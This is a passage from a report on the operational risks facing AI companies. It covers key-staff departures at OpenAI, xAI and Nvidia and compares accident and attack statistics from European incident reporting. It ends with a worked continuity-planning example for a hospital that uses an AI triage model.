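More than 100 OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic over the weekend, according to Holmes, Gardizy and colleagues in *OpenAI’s Customers Consider Defecting to Anthropic, Microsoft, Google*. Fortune (2023) advised customers to have contingency plans because OpenAI might not be able to provide a reliable service after losing so many people.

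In a message OpenAI published after his return, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee or customer. This is compatible with the other reports if the customers were only asking about alternatives and the employees who had resigned changed their minds. Three researchers did rejoin. But according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), Sutskever never came back to work. He formally remained an employee until May 2024, so anyone counting resignations would have dated his loss six months too late.

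In his message, Altman also named 17 leaders who were "clearly ready to run the company without me". By February 2025, at least five of them had left: Mira Murati, Jan Leike, John Schulman, Miles Brundage and Lilian Weng. Murati, Weng and Schulman later worked together at Thinking Machines Lab, which Murati founded. OpenAI kept its leadership together during the crisis but lost a good part of it over the next 15 months. These later losses were easier to handle because the company had time to replace each person before the next left.

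The crisis may not have caused those departures. Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told different people opposite things and set executives against one another. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she still wanted him to stay, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" without him. If executives distrusted one another before the dismissal, some might have left anyway.

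### The end of the Superalignment team

A company can also lose the people who do one kind of work while its products continue as normal. In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. In May 2024, both leaders resigned within a few days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs. OpenAI demonstrated a new model, GPT-4o, in the same week.

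About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Good documentation could not have preserved that influence, so a successor who had read all of his research notes could still have failed to get the chips needed to continue the team's work.

The team's problems began before its leaders resigned. OpenAI had promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. According to Kahn's sources, the team never received anything close to that, and managers routinely rejected its requests for more. One source said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. The team published one notable paper in December 2023, on using a weaker model to control a stronger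 one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

Five of the sources said that the shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working. This is the best evidence that his absence itself did harm. However, one source said the shortage had existed from the start. The November crisis also removed several directors and strengthened Altman's position, so the company's priorities may have changed for reasons unrelated to Sutskever's absence. Leike's resignation is even less useful for measuring the effect of a departure, because the shortage, which he complained about when he left, had already slowed the research and probably contributed to his decision to leave.

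After the resignations, Schulman took over the research on long-term risks, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI disbands team dedicated to mitigating existential risk of AI*. He later left too. OpenAI has since closed or divided three more teams with related work. The Next Web describes the end of the AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the world was for highly capable AI, and of the Mission Alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports what happened to the Mission Alignment staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* covers the Preparedness team.

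| Team | Ended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Both leaders resigned, and OpenAI reassigned about 25 people |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | OpenAI reassigned all seven members and made the leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist" |
| Preparedness | August 2026 | OpenAI divided the team's work among other groups |

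The first two teams ended when their leaders resigned. Achiam stayed at OpenAI, so the end of Mission Alignment was a management decision. According to Calcalist, OpenAI defends the August change as a way to integrate safety work more closely with model development. If the same people still do the same work in other groups, the table overstates the loss. But a reassigned researcher may have a new manager with other priorities, and the work can then stop even though nobody has left the company.

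### The founders of xAI

Musk founded xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, in July 2023 with 11 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. All 11 had left by the end of March 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Elon Musk face à une fuite de talents* (2026) gives the roles of several:

- Kyle Kosic, who was responsible for infrastructure, joined OpenAI in mid-2024.
- Igor Babuschkin, Grok's chief architect, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm.
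- Greg Yang, who worked on the mathematical theory of neural networks, left in January 2026 because of his health.
- Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, left in February 2026, a day after Yuhuai Wu. Ba had helped to invent the Adam optimiser.

The early founder departures from xAI had little in common, but the later ones came close together. More than half of the founders had left by mid-February, according to Dagens' *Half of xAI's cofounders are gone*, and the rest left within about seven weeks.

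SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February, and Musk then reorganised the company. He wrote that this had "required parting ways with some people", so he may have dismissed some of those who left. The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk’s xAI founding team fully exits* (2026) attributes the later exits mainly to the restructuring, which changed people's responsibilities and made xAI less independent.

The founders and senior engineers who left had worked on models, training systems and core infrastructure. Outsiders cannot tell which projects suffered. Grok had 3.4% of the world's chatbot traffic in January 2026, compared with 64.5% for ChatGPT, but the wave of departures in February and March came too late to have caused this. Grok's weak position may instead have led to the reorganisation. In March, Musk said that xAI "was not built right" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. On this account,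 the departures were partly a remedy for the company's problems, though Musk had an obvious interest in presenting them as planned.

To replace the staff it had lost, xAI brought in managers from SpaceX and Tesla to review its work and hired two senior engineers, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, from Cursor. SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion in August. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) relays a report, based on five anonymous insiders, that Musk told Cursor's staff at about that time that xAI had "fallen behind" its rivals. If the report is accurate, Musk did not think xAI had recovered by then, five months after the last founder left.

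SpaceX bought Cursor to try to solve a shortage of skilled staff. Buying a company has an advantage over hiring individuals, because its engineers already know how to work together. But the purchase led OpenAI, which supplied models to Cursor, to announce that it would end Cursor's access to them.

In November 2026, the company laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* says this was most of the team. An employer planning layoffs can choose the date and have staff hand over their work first, which it can seldom do when staff resign. Losing their knowledge also matters less if the company intends to abandon the product.

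### The resignation of Nvidia's chief executive

Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and led it for 33 years, resigned on 12 November 2026. Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell by more than 14% early that day before regaining some of the loss. The fall shows that investors expected the resignation to hurt the company, but it is not evidence that any chips were delayed.

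The board appointed Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, as interim chief executive and said it expected operations, commitments to customers and plans for new products to continue without interruption. The directors made this forecast on the first day, when they needed to reassure investors. It is probably right for the near future, because Nvidia had already planned much of its work. Three days before the resignation, for example, a Korean telecommunications company announced an agreement with Nvidia to develop a system for 2028. If Huang's absence leads to worse decisions about new chips, customers may not see the results for years.

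Kress also kept her job as chief financial officer, so Nvidia depends on her for two of its most senior positions until the board finds a permanent successor. Her absence would now do more damage than before.

Huang resigned after a board inquiry into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The board said it had no reason to believe that the effort had compromised company secrets. The reports do not establish that the effort caused him to resign. If it had, his departure would have been the result of an attack, but Nvidia would have needed a successor just as urgently.

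### How AI-written code changes the risk

Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. This could make the company more dependent on the few people who understand that code, or less dependent if AI assistants help their successors understand it.

The evidence for the first claim is indirect. Anthropic's figure, which nobody outside the company has checked, measures who wrote the code, not who understands it. An engineer who plans a program carefully and reads every line Claude produces may understand it as well as if they had typed it themselves, but an engineer who approves it after a quick look will not.

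There is even less evidence for the second claim. Assistants can explain code, but none of the cases above shows one replacing the knowledge of someone who left. A company could test this by planting a fault in a program and asking engineers new to the program to repair it without contacting its author. If only half of them used an assistant, the difference in repair times would show how much the assistant helped.

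How much a coding assistant could help a successor would depend on the kind of knowledge that was missing. Suppose a departed engineer wrote a script that removes certain documents from a model's training data. An assistant could read the script and identify which documents it removes, but it could not reliably explain why unless someone had recorded the reason. AI-written code may have an advantage here, because the engineer had to tell the assistant what to write, and a successor can read those instructions if the company keeps them. No coding assistant could replace other losses, such as Sutskever's influence over OpenAI's budget or the willingness of 747 people to keep working there.

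Relying on an AI assistant also makes engineers less dependent on colleagues and more dependent on a supplier. During Claude's outage on 3 September 2026, engineers who needed Claude to understand their own software would have had trouble repairing that software. At Anthropic, a fault that stops Claude for customers might also stop the copy that engineers need to find the fault, unless that copy runs on separate equipment.

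## Incident counts: how often accidents and attacks cause disruption

In some industries, companies have to report serious outages whatever the cause, so regulators can compare accidents with attacks. These counts do not separate AI from other computing, but AI services depend on the same networks, power supplies and data centres.

### Telecommunications

European telecom operators must tell their national regulator about security incidents, including accidental outages, that significantly affect service. Each year, the regulators send ENISA the incidents that exceed agreed thresholds. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) counts 188 incidents from 28 countries, nearly all of them outages. It measures harm in *user-hours*, the number of affected users multiplied by the length of the incident in hours.

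| Cause | Incidents | Share of incidents | User-hours lost (millions) | Share of user-hours | Average per incident (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 | 60% | 548 | 31% | 4.8 |
| Human errors | 35 | 19% | 402 | 23% | 11.5 |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 605 | 35% | 24.2 |
| Malicious actions | 15 | 8% | 184 | 11% | 12.3 |

System failures caused the most incidents, but natural phenomena caused the most harm in user-hours. The average storm or flood did five times as much harm as the average system failure because it affected more people or lasted longer. Malicious actions ranked last on both measures, although the average attack did about two and a half times as much harm as the average system failure.

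Most of the attacks were physical. Three cases of arson led to 93 million lost user-hours, seven deliberate cable cuts to 61 million and three cable thefts to 30 million. These account for all 184 million, so attacks over the internet apparently contributed very little in 2024. Internet attacks are more common in the longer record, where denial-of-service attacks made up nearly half of the 114 malicious incidents between 2012 and 2024.

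The ranking of causes by number of incidents is much more stable than the ranking by harm. System failures made up about 60% of incidents in both 2023 and 2024, but their share of lost user-hours fell from 88% to 31%. Human error caused the most harm in 2021, when ENISA attributed 90% of lost user-hours to it and only 7% to system failures. System failures caused the most harm in 2023, and natural phenomena did in 2024. A few very large incidents can decide the ranking by harm, so one year's ranking is a poor predictor of the next year's.

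The ranking also depends on how regulators classify causes. They record the event that started the incident as its root cause, so if a storm cuts a power line and a phone mast's battery then runs out, the cause is a natural phenomenon. Failed software updates are harder to classify, and in 2024 regulators put some under human errors (341 million user-hours) and others under system failures (183 million). If they had put all of them under system failures, that category would have ranked first, with about 889 million user-hours.

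A lower reporting threshold changes the result even more. Romania's regulator, ANCOM, counted 861 telecom incidents in 2024, more than four times ENISA's total for 28 countries. Users lost 154 million hours of service, less than a tenth of ENISA's total, so most incidents were small. ANCOM attributed over 55% of them to power supply problems and 40 (5%) to system errors. ENISA has no main category for power supply and counts many power cuts as system failures.

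ENISA also reports on incidents at trust services, the companies that issue electronic signatures and the certificates that prove a website's identity. According to its *Annual Report Trust Services Security Incidents 2024* (2025), system failures caused more than half of the incidents, but malicious actions accounted for over 92% of the lost user-hours.

### Finance

Since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union have had to report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. An incident is major if it exceeds thresholds for measures such as downtime, affected customers or financial loss. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counted 3,383 such incidents in 2025. The count leaves out about 15% of the incidents that firms had notified, because their final reports had not arrived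 by early February 2026.

Firms could name more than one cause per incident. They blamed system failures for half of the incidents, external events for 32%, failed processes for 19% and human error for 12%. They classified 10% as related to cybersecurity. Some of these incidents may not have stopped any service, since 31% of the reported attack techniques involved copying or altering data, a category that includes identity theft.

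The total is a count of firms' reports rather than separate events. On 27 February 2025, a storage component failed in the central payment system that euro-area banks use to settle large transactions. The system was unavailable for about ten hours, and every firm that exceeded the thresholds had to file its own report. Small banks tend to share suppliers, so a single failure can also produce dozens of reports. A supplier's accident therefore affects the percentages much more than an equally long outage at one bank.

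In almost 60% of the incidents, fewer than 1,000 clients noticed anything. The cost figures are less reliable, because almost 40% of reports gave no costs and the supervisors suspect that some firms wrongly left out the time their own staff spent on the incident.

### Data centres

The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators and certifies their buildings, relies on voluntary surveys. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that half of the operators surveyed in 2025 had experienced an outage they considered impactful in the previous three years. About one in ten of these outages was serious or severe, meaning it caused at least some financial loss and damage to the operator's reputation.

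Power problems caused 45% of the most recent impactful outages, down from 54% a year earlier. Only 96 operators answered this question, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, and the drop may be due to chance.

Attacks were again a minor cause in a separate survey in early 2026, in which operators who had suffered major outages could name up to three common causes. Cyberattacks were named by 9% of those with network outages and 15% of those with software or system outages. Uptime's information security category can't be used to count attacks, because it also includes wrong settings and disruptions that staff cause while installing security updates.

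Uptime assigns causes differently from the regulators. It expects a well-built data centre to survive a power cut, so if the local grid fails and a generator does not start, it blames the generator. It also treats human error as a contributing factor rather than a root cause, and 92% of operators said that human error had contributed to their major outages. Reports attribute 19% of telecom incidents and 12% of financial incidents to human error. Uptime's figure is probably higher because it asked whether anyone's mistake had played a part, however small, and not because data-centre staff are more careless than bank staff.

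### When attacks suddenly overtake accidents

ENISA also publishes a database that combines incident reports from energy, transport, banking, health and other sectors. In June 2026, it gave these figures for the two largest causes:

| Year | Malicious actions: incidents | System failures: incidents | Malicious actions: user-hours (millions) | System failures: user-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
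| 2024 | 466 | 753 | 805 | 619 |
| 2025 | 941 | 447 | 22 | 187 |

In 2024, system failures were more numerous than attacks, but attacks did more harm, measured in user-hours. In 2025, attacks were more numerous, but system failures did more harm. Which of the two appears to have become the main problem therefore depends on whether one counts incidents or user-hours.

ENISA's figures do not reliably support either conclusion. CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency team, notes in its critique *Incident Reporting* (2026) that ENISA did not explain the sudden rise in attacks. A new European cybersecurity law was taking effect at different times in different countries, which changed who had to report and what they had to report. In Austria's data, voluntary reports involve attacks much more often than mandatory ones, so an increase in voluntary reporting could produce the same pattern without any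 increase in attacks. One small country with a low reporting threshold could also outweigh several large ones in the total. CERT.at considers the figures unfit for making decisions.

The user-hours support this criticism. The total for all causes fell from 2.4 billion in 2024 to 244 million in 2025. Europe's infrastructure is unlikely to have become ten times more reliable in a year, so missing or differently reported data probably explain much of the fall.

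### What AI incident databases record

Huwyler classified 133 cases from the AI Incident Database, all from May to November 2025. Of these, 81 (61%) were misuse, 36 (27%) were unreliable outputs and 7 (5%) concerned the supply chain. The 61% does not measure how often attackers disrupt AI systems, because misuse includes deepfakes and disinformation, where someone uses a working AI system to harm other people.

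Every case fitted one of Huwyler's categories. None of these categories covers hardware faults, accidental outages or staff losses, so such disruptions were probably rare in the database.

This is mostly because the database collects cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. If a processor fails and a developer loses a day of training, the AI system has not harmed anyone outside the company. The largest training runs can stop several times a day, but the public does not normally hear about it. An outage at a chatbot company may affect millions of people, but the harm comes from the system being unavailable rather than from anything it did. Providers usually record outages on their own status pages instead. The OECD's incident database, however, did include the widely reported outages of September 2026.

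News reports are weak evidence even for outages that become public. Uptime rates the accuracy of its own collection of public reports as "poor", because they mainly cover large interruptions to consumer services and often lack details. It found 122 publicly reported outages worldwide in 2025, but does not treat that number as an estimate of how many occurred. Uptime's surveys do not yet provide better evidence for AI, because most large AI data centres opened too recently. Donnellan and colleagues say the frequency and causes of failures at these sites are not yet well understood.

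### Risks named in documents

Accidents and deliberate harm seem equally common in a different kind of collection. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gathered 1,612 descriptions of AI risks from 65 documents. It classified 34% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. The documents did not make the intent clear for the other 31%.

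These percentages are shares of the risks experts have written about, not of actual incidents. A risk that has never occurred counts as much as one that occurs every day, and a document that lists 40 risks counts 40 times as much as one that lists a single risk. The difference between 34% and 35% is about 16 risks, so adding one long document could reverse their order.

"Intentional" is also broader than "attack", because Slattery and colleagues use it for any expected result of pursuing a goal. If a company knowingly replaces its workers with an AI system, for example, the job losses are intentional. None of the repository's 24 risk subdomains is specifically about hardware faults, power cuts or the loss of staff. The closest, a lack of capability or robustness, concerns systems that perform unreliably.

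### Missing attacks and missing accidents

Some attacks are never counted, because attackers who want to steal data or subtly damage a model try to avoid notice. Other incidents are recorded under the wrong cause. A company may call an attack a technical fault to avoid admitting that its security failed, or blame a sophisticated attacker for its own mistake. Engineers can also misjudge the cause, as Cloudflare's did when they at first mistook the effects of a faulty file for a denial-of-service attack.

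In ENISA's combined data for 2025, the cause is unknown for 473 of the 1,954 incidents. If all of these were attacks, malicious actions would account for 72% of incidents instead of 48%. If they were all system failures, system failures and malicious actions would be nearly equal in number. The ranking by user-hours would hardly change, since the unexplained incidents account for only 1.1 million user-hours. That figure may be too low, because an organisation that cannot identify the cause of an incident may also not know how many people the incident affected.

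Some attackers want publicity, which raises the count instead. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA* describes a set of incidents that includes only attacks. Political activists carried out most of them, and one pro-Russian group made more than 60% of the claims. Only 2% of the denial-of-service attacks apparently disrupted a service, so comparing the number of these attacks with the number of outages would make attacks seem far more disruptive than they are.

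Slow losses, such as the departure of experienced staff, are much harder to count than outages. When a service stops, customers complain and monitoring software records the time. But no regulator requires a report when an experienced engineer leaves, and if a colleague later makes a mistake as a result, the incident will probably be recorded as human error or a failed process. Uptime's survey lists insufficient staff among the ways human error contributes to outages, but it has no question about the departure of particular experts.

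User-hours miss other kinds of harm as well. No user-hours are lost when a training run produces a damaged model without anyone noticing, or when someone steals a model that remains online. An hour without an entertainment chatbot counts the same as an hour without a system that doctors use in an emergency.

Short records can also miss rare disasters. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year and does as much harm as 50 ordinary years. In the long run, it causes as much harm as all ordinary incidents together. Yet a 13-year record, like ENISA's for telecoms, has a 77% chance (0.98¹³) of not including it. An analyst who relied on a record without the disaster would miss half of the expected harm. The disaster could be an accident, such as an earthquake, or an attack, so the omission does not consistently bias the comparison between accidents and attacks in one direction.

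### What the counts say about spending

The total harm from a cause does not show how much of that harm another euro would prevent. Suppose telecom operators can afford one more project and have two options that cost the same. Better flood defences would prevent 1% of the user-hours lost to natural phenomena, while better locks and alarms would prevent 5% of those lost to malicious actions. At the 2024 figures, the flood defences would save about 6 million user-hours a year and the locks and alarms about 9 million. The locks and alarms would be the better choice, although natural phenomena did more than three times as much harm as malicious actions. The percentages are invented, and none of the incident counts provides real ones.

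The counts also depend on what organisations have already spent on protection. The European Supervisory Authorities suggest that cybersecurity incidents are relatively rare in finance because banks' defences work. If so, a bank that cut its security budget because the count was low might soon have more incidents. Spending also limits disruption from accidents. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, the data centres of major banks and insurers kept running on backup generators, so a low count of power failures would be a bad reason to stop maintaining them. Past counts are an even weaker guide to future attacks than to future accidents, because attackers adapt.

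The counts can show an organisation which problems it should not ignore. In the mandatory reports for telecoms and finance, accidents greatly outnumber attacks, so a plan that covers only attacks would miss most of the serious incidents. Ignoring attacks would also be a mistake, because the trust-service figures show that a small number of them can do most of the harm.

These records suggest that failed software changes are the best candidate for further spending. In 2024 they caused European telecom users to lose about 524 million user-hours, more than any other single technical cause. Mistakes in configuration and change management were also the most common cause of major network outages in Uptime's survey, and several of OpenAI's outages in 2026 began with a faulty configuration. An AI company would probably gain more from this spending if it does not yet test each change on a small part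 of its service, but it would need its own outage records and costs to estimate how much.

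## Planning for accidents and attacks together

People who depend on a service usually need it back before anyone knows why it stopped. *All-hazards planning* therefore prepares for the loss of a function whether the cause is an accident or an attack. It builds on *continuity planning*, the methods that hospitals, banks and public agencies use to keep essential work going through a disruption.

NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010) divides contingency planning for a computer system into seven steps. An organisation writes a policy, analyses what an outage would do, takes preventive measures, chooses ways to recover, writes the plan, tests it and keeps it up to date. ISO 22301, an international standard for business continuity, requires a similar cycle but covers the whole organisation. NIST's guide does not cover the work that a system supports. A hospital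 that followed only this guide might repair its server on schedule but have no plan for treating patients during the outage.

### Setting the recovery targets

Suppose a hospital's emergency department receives eight patients an hour. A nurse enters each patient's symptoms, and a model hosted by an outside company suggests how urgent the case is. The nurse makes the final decision. A small server in the hospital adds the hospital's instructions to each request and stores the results. One engineer maintains the server.

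The hospital starts with an *impact analysis*, which identifies the work that relies on the system, how harm grows the longer an outage lasts, and the people and equipment needed to recover. Nurses can assess patients without the model, but doctors use the stored results to decide whom to see next. The hospital decides it can manage for six hours before those records must be complete again. NIST calls this limit the *maximum tolerable downtime*.

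The *recovery time objective* (RTO) is the longest system outage the hospital has decided it can accept. It has to be shorter than six hours because staff need time to catch up afterwards. In a four-hour outage, nurses would fill in 32 paper forms. If a crash had also destroyed the last hour of records, staff would have to recreate eight more records. At three minutes each, the 40 records would take a clerk two hours, so the hospital sets the RTO at four hours.

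The *recovery point objective* (RPO) is the largest loss of recent data or work, measured in time, that the hospital has decided it can accept. The hospital sets it at one hour. Hourly copies would miss this target if each took ten minutes to write, because a crash just before a copy was finished would leave only the previous one, which would be 70 minutes out of date. The hospital therefore needs to start a copy at least every 50 minutes.

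Both targets assume that somebody can tell when the system has failed and which data are good. This assumption holds for a crashed server, but much less well for a model that gives wrong answers or a network with an intruder in it.

### Choosing and testing a fallback

A faster recovery costs more to prepare but reduces the cost of each outage. Suppose the hospital expects two outages a year that would each last a day if it simply waited, and that each hour without the system costs €3,000 in extra staff time. These invented figures give the following yearly costs:

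| Fallback | Time without the system | Cost of the fallback | Cost of outages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper forms until the provider recovers | 24 hours | €5,000 | €144,000 | €149,000 |
| A second provider, with a manual switch | 4 hours | €40,000 | €24,000 | €64,000 |
| A second provider that is always running | 5 minutes | €200,000 | €500 | €200,500 |

The manual switch has the lowest total. NIST recommends drawing the two costs as curves and choosing the point where they cross, but the lowest total can lie elsewhere, so adding them up is safer. The calculation leaves out the harm to patients whose heart attacks are not recognised in time. If nurses without the model missed such cases more often, the hospital might reasonably pay for the fastest option.

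NIST distinguishes three kinds of backup site. A *cold* site has space and electricity but no computers, a *warm* site has some of the equipment, and a *hot* site is ready to take over. A second AI provider can likewise be cold, warm or hot. If the hospital has only signed a contract, it still has to connect its software and test the answers from the second provider's model, which could take weeks. To meet a four-hour RTO, it must do that work in advance and repeat the tests whenever either provider changes its model.

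Several customers may also have reserved the same backup. NIST warns that a commercial site may not have room for all of them after a large disaster, and advises customers to negotiate in advance who gets priority. An AI provider could have the same problem when a competitor's service fails and thousands of companies switch over within minutes. The hospital should therefore ask for reserved capacity in its contract.

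The written plan has to name the people who can start it and the people who replace them if they are away. NIST says each recovery team should be large enough to work without some of its members, and suggests training staff from another region or hiring contractors in case a disaster affects everyone nearby. In the phase after recovery, which NIST calls *reconstitution*, staff check that the system works properly before they return to normal operation.

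### The hospital's four emergencies

**The provider has an outage.** At 9:00 the model stops answering, and the nurses switch to paper. Moving to the second provider takes 90 minutes and checking its answers takes another 30, so the hospital has to decide by 11:00 to be sure of meeting its RTO. Waiting until then avoids an unnecessary switch if the outage is short. The records are safe on the hospital's own server, so the RPO doesn't matter here.

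The supplier failure that affected OpenAI's models on 23 July 2026 lasted nearly seven hours. If the hospital had been using those models without a second provider, it would have exceeded its recovery time objective (RTO) by almost three hours. Claude's outage of 3 September lasted less than three hours, so the hospital could have met its RTO using paper alone.

**The model becomes corrupted.** On Monday at 8:00, the provider installs a faulty setting, and the model starts rating some urgent cases as minor. Nobody notices until Thursday at 8:00. By then, 576 patients have passed through the department, and if the fault affected 2% of them, about 12 received a wrong rating. The system was never down, so the hospital met its RTO and RPO.

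The hospital needs a way to detect the fault, such as sending the model 50 past cases every hour and comparing its answers with the correct ones. If the fault changes one answer in 50 at random, each run has a 64% chance of including a wrong answer, and three runs have a 95% chance. But the test would miss a fault that affects only infants if all 50 cases were adults, so the hospital should keep changing the cases. It also has to measure how much the answers normally vary, or it will get too many false alarms.

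Once staff suspect the model, they should stop using it even though it is still running. They can then switch to the second provider while doctors review the 576 cases, starting with patients who may still be in danger. The hospital should keep and mark the doubtful records, because doctors need them to find the patients.

**The only engineer leaves.** Six weeks later, the digital key that gives the hospital access to the model expires, and nobody else knows how to renew it. A contractor needs three days to arrive and two more to understand the software, so the outage lasts five days, 30 times the recovery time objective (RTO). The hospital can't use its second provider if only the engineer knew how to switch to it.

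Written instructions and a second trained person would probably have reduced this to a short interruption. The hospital can find such gaps beforehand by running a drill in which the engineer watches but may not speak. Any question the others cannot answer shows what they still have to learn or write down.

**Criminals encrypt the hospital's servers and demand a ransom for the key.** The model and the second provider's model still work, but the hospital cannot reach either from its own network. Staff now have to work on paper for days. NIST considers manual work suitable mainly for short disruptions, so the hospital also keeps two laptops that never connect to its network. They have their own mobile connection and a separate account with the provider, and staff could use them to restore basic triage within the four hours.

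Investigators then find that the criminals broke in 12 days earlier. The newest copy of the server is less than an hour old, but it may contain the software that let them in. The hospital has to rebuild its server from a copy made before the break-in, replace every password and access key, and import the recent patient records only after checking them. It can still meet its RPO for the records if the criminals could not delete or encrypt the recent copies, but it will almost certainly miss its RTO for the full system.

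The table shows how much each measure helps in the four cases.

| Measure | Provider outage | Corrupted model | Loss of the engineer | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper triage | Covers the first hours | Lets staff stop using the model | Covers an outage that nobody can repair | Has to last for days |
| Tested second provider | Restores the service | Replaces the model once somebody notices the fault | Helps only if somebody else can switch | No help while the hospital's network is down |
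| Copies of records at least every 50 minutes | Not needed | Preserve the cases for review | No help | Supply recent records after a check |
| Older copies kept off the network | Not needed | Help if the hospital's own instructions caused the fault | No help | Supply clean software |
| Hourly test cases | Confirm that the service is back | Reveal the fault | No help | Help to check the rebuilt system |
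| Second trained person and written instructions | Help if the engineer is away | Help if the engineer is away | Main protection | Speed up the rebuilding |
| Separate laptops | No help | No help | No help | Restore a basic service |

### When protection against one danger increases another

**Spare copies of a model.** The provider, not the hospital, holds the model's parameters and has to decide how many copies to keep. Suppose each storage site has a 5% chance a year of losing its copy and a 0.5% chance of having it stolen, all independently. A second copy reduces the chance of losing the model from 5% to 0.25%, and a third reduces it to about 0.01%. The chance of theft rises from 0.5% to 1% with the second copy and to nearly 1.5% with the third. The second copy is clearly worth having, but the third adds as much risk of theft for much less protection against loss.

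Encryption improves this trade-off, because a thief gains little from a stored copy without the key. The provider must also protect the key from loss. It can divide the key among five people so that any three can reconstruct it, which preserves access if two are lost and prevents two dishonest employees from decrypting the model. This works for stored copies, but a spare system ready to serve customers has to hold the model in usable form, so it needs the same protections as the main system.

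A hospital that wants a fallback on its own premises can avoid most of the problem by using a model whose developer has already published the parameters. An attacker then has no secret model to steal, though the hospital still has to protect its patients' data.

A second engineer makes the hospital less dependent on the first, but is also another person who could misuse a password or have it stolen. The best answer is to teach many people how to run the system but give few of them access to it. Several people can study the instructions and practise on a copy of the system that contains no patient data. For a real emergency, the hospital keeps an administrator account that two people have to open together and that records everything they do.

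Opening the account takes two authorised people, so the hospital needs to authorise more than two. If each person is unreachable 20% of the time, independently of the others, two people are both available only 64% of the time. With four authorised people, at least two are available 97% of the time, and none of them can misuse the account alone.

A standby system that copies every change immediately is very useful after a crash, but if criminals encrypt the main system's files, the standby may copy the encrypted files within seconds. An automatic switch would then move users to an equally damaged system. Accidental deletions spread the same way. An attacker might also disable the main system to push users onto a backup with weaker security. NIST tells planners to check that a backup site's security measures are compatible with the system's own.

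The switch can safely be automatic if the two systems share no changing data. For example, the hospital's server could send each new request to whichever provider answers, although a mistake in the hospital's instructions would still affect both. If the standby has copied data or settings from the failed system, a person should approve the switch unless even a few minutes' delay would be dangerous. A second standby that runs several hours behind gives staff time to stop damage from being copied to it.

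**Which backup to restore.** Restoring the newest complete copy after a crash loses the least work, but after an attack staff need the last copy made before the intruder got in. In the hospital's case, that copy is at least 12 days old, so keeping only a week of copies would leave the hospital without one. It can instead keep frequent copies for two days, one a day for a month and one a month for a year. This takes about 100 copies, while keeping every frequent copy for a year would take more than 10,000.

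Staff may have to choose a backup copy before they know what caused the failure. In that case, they can install the old software and the newest data on a separate machine and examine both there. They should also save an exact image of the failed server before wiping it, since a hasty repair can destroy evidence of the cause. This takes time, so it makes sense to keep using paper or the separate laptops for patients while the engineers work.

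### One plan for both, or separate security planning

The best argument for a single plan is that staff respond the same way in the first hour whenever the service stops. Nurses switch to paper whether a cable has failed or criminals have cut it. If a hospital had separate plans for accidents and attacks, staff would have to diagnose the problem before they knew which plan to use. They could get that diagnosis wrong, as Cloudflare's engineers at first did during an outage in November 2025.

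*AI incident response plans*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, recommends a combined plan that covers inaccurate or biased AI answers as well as attacks. The plan adapts the six stages that security teams use: preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. It also sets out in advance who may stop the system. The organisation needs a record of the model's normal performance so that staff can tell when it gets worse. The advice focuses on models that give harmful answers and barely covers power cuts or missing staff.

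In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) gives a more general reason to plan for recovery. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that have complex interactions between their parts and leave little time to react. Nobody can list all these interactions in advance, so a plan organised by cause will miss some. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more common, and argues that firms and countries that recover well could overtake rivals that adopted AI earlier. He supports this with hypothetical scenarios, which show that it could happen but not how likely it is.

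Mishra and colleagues propose a framework that covers both accidents and attacks. It divides the work into prevention before a system goes into use and recovery afterwards. A shared plan makes the most sense for recovery, because users need the same service back whether an accident or an attack disrupted it.

Prevention is harder to share because attackers, unlike storms, adapt to defences. Security staff therefore need their own tests and information about current attacks. They also need some secrecy, since a plan that lists every backup and emergency account would help an intruder. A separate budget stops a committee from neglecting attacks just because none succeeded last year.

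The hospital can combine the two approaches by having everyone follow one plan for keeping patients safe and restoring triage, while the security team runs its own programme for preventing and investigating attacks. Before restoration, the security team has to confirm which copies are safe to use. A service-continuity guide from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, likewise treats linking continuity planning with incident response as a separate step. Because the hospital has only one engineer, it would have to hire outside security help, and should sign the contract before it needs that help.

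### What the rules require

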